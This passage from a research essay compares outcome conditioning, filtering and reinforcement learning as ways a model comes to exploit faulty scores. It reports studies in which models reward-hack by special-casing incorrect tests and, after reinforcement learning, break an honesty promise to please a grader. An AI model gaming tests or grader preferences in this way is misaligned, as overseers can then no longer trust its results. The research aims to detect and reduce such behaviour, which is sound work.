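Reinforcement learning puts all the weight on part C, because part C increases persuasiveness most efficiently. Filtering also selects answers in which part A happened to do well. Marks concluded that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever causes a high score, while filtering responds only to what correlates with a high score.

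Maximization can also do better than conditioning in the same model. If part A averages 3, training puts all the weight on it, and persuasiveness and truth both average 3. Conditioning the original model on a persuasiveness of 3 gives answers whose truth averages only 2.

Paul Christiano replied that the result depends on the example's model being able to change only the weights of three fixed parts. He argued that a model flexible enough to represent the penalized optimum would reach the same distribution as exponential conditioning. Marks agreed that the example's model lacked this flexibility, but didn't expect real networks to represent that distribution very well either. Marks also put little weight on the example as an explanation of real failures, because it doesn't reproduce the way best-of-n sampling also exploits faulty scores.

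Other participants questioned whether filtering is safer at equal performance. Jenner suspected that it seems safe because people rarely filter hard enough to match a model trained with reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah expected extreme outputs to be a bigger problem for filtering, because reinforcement learning can raise scores by changing how the model works, whereas filtering has to find ever more unusual answers. Shlegeris argued that nobody can say which method is worse at a given score without knowing how score and true value are related.

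This debate is about filtering, which examines each finished answer. Outcome conditioning only asks the model for a highly rated answer, and the result may not earn that rating. Training also changes the network, so it too may learn to produce answers that look good but aren't.

### Language models that receive a rating

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a marker for good or bad text in front of passages during a language model's initial training, then prompted the model with the good marker. They tested whether this made models avoid offensive language, avoid personal information, and follow a style guide for code. This conditional training reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and kept most of the models' general ability. It balanced the two best among the methods they compared, which included weighting examples by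 reward.

In that experiment, the same automatic raters labelled the training text and measured the results, so it shows that a model can follow a rating. But a model that had learned to exploit a rater's mistakes would also have scored well. Detecting such exploitation would take a second, more reliable measure, like the large reward model in the best-of-n comparison.

*A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* introduces software for conditioning on a number instead of a good or bad marker. The software is meant to let researchers repeat OpenAI's work on summaries using conditioning alone. The essay reports no experiment. It suggests requesting a rating of 2 when the highest rating in training was 1, which gives up the protection that a target within the training range offers against exploiting a faulty score.

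Rating existing text has one advantage that doesn't depend on the target. Roger Dearnaley pointed out in the discussion of Shlegeris's essay that a capable model can't persuade its raters to reward it if they rate only text by people or weaker models. But fewer of the ratings then cover the kind of text the finished model will write, so developers probably need more ratings.

### Hacking learned from honest answers

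Training on selected outputs can also go wrong when every label is correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was incorrect. The model could pass the incorrect test only by adding a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
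2. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any hacks that remained. An automatic judge did most of the checking, and the researchers also inspected the answers by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction that encouraged hacking and trained the model on the honest answers, including the reasoning that came before each one.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

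The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. Hacking fell when the researchers kept the instruction during training. Training without the instruction on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as training with it on hacks alone. One commenter thought this comparison was misleading, because a model trained with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

The reasoning in the selected examples likely explains this. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. The model may have learned to think about passing the tests, which sometimes led it to hack on new problems. The deleted instruction resembles a hidden confounder.

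The effect depended on the starting model. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal agreed with commenters that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a valuable further test. The researchers confirmed the effect in only one kind of coding task, and said it almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack today.

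The experiment used filtered imitation, in which the user has no rating to request. It still bears on outcome conditioning, which also learns from successful records. None of these records contained a hack, yet the trained model hacked, so checking the outcome of every record doesn't ensure that a model learns only the approved behaviour.

Azarbal has since described the reverse procedure as a remedy, in which developers generate answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers under instructions that tolerate misbehaviour.

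### Models that try to please the grader

A model can exploit a faulty score even if it has no representation of the score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a game-playing program whose boat spun around to collect points. This was reward hacking. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. It may behave well for as long as it predicts that cheating would be caught, so it is hard to recognise from its behaviour.

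*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. The researchers train one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores its work, rewards one behaviour and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies act differently and each follows the grader, the model gives more weight to what the grader rewards than to what the leadership prefers. The researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

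They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete it only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
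| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, while there was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In a separate comparison, training an open model to hack its rewards raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The documents may have had side effects. In the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent. The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

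One explanation for such an effect is that pleasing the grader can help on every kind of task. If training covers 100 kinds of task in equal numbers, a trick that works on only one kind can earn extra reward in at most 1% of episodes, while working out what the grader wants can help in all of them. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a formal account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning, and also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments.

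A conditioned model trained once on fixed human records doesn't go through this process, because training never rewards its own attempts to please a grader. But it learns to predict what people wrote given the rating each text received, and knowing what raters like improves those predictions. So it could also learn the grader's preferences and act on them when a user requests a high rating. If the developer repeatedly trains it on its own best-rated outputs, selection can also make attempts to please the grader more common.

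### A fair comparison

None of these experiments trains both an outcome-conditioned model and a maximizer on the same faulty score and compares them when they are equally useful. The best-of-n work compares a filter with reinforcement learning, Korbak, Shi and colleagues use the same score for training and testing, and Højmark and colleagues study models trained with reinforcement learning.

A fair test would start both methods from the same base model, use the same proxy score for both, and hold back a more reliable score for the final check. The experiment on summaries that Marks proposed could take this form. The researchers would compare the models at several matched proxy scores rather than at equal KL divergence, since equal KL divergence can correspond to different amounts of improvement. They would also need to try both ordinary and extreme requests, and to include a maximizer with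 capped scores, because a cap alone removed most of the difference in the adversarial-sentence example.

Højmark and colleagues' method could provide a second measurement. Researchers would give copies of the conditioned model and the maximizer opposite beliefs about the grader, and ask all the conditioned copies for the same high rating. If the conditioned copies followed the grader less than the maximizer's copies did, that would be direct evidence that conditioning produces less reward-seeking.
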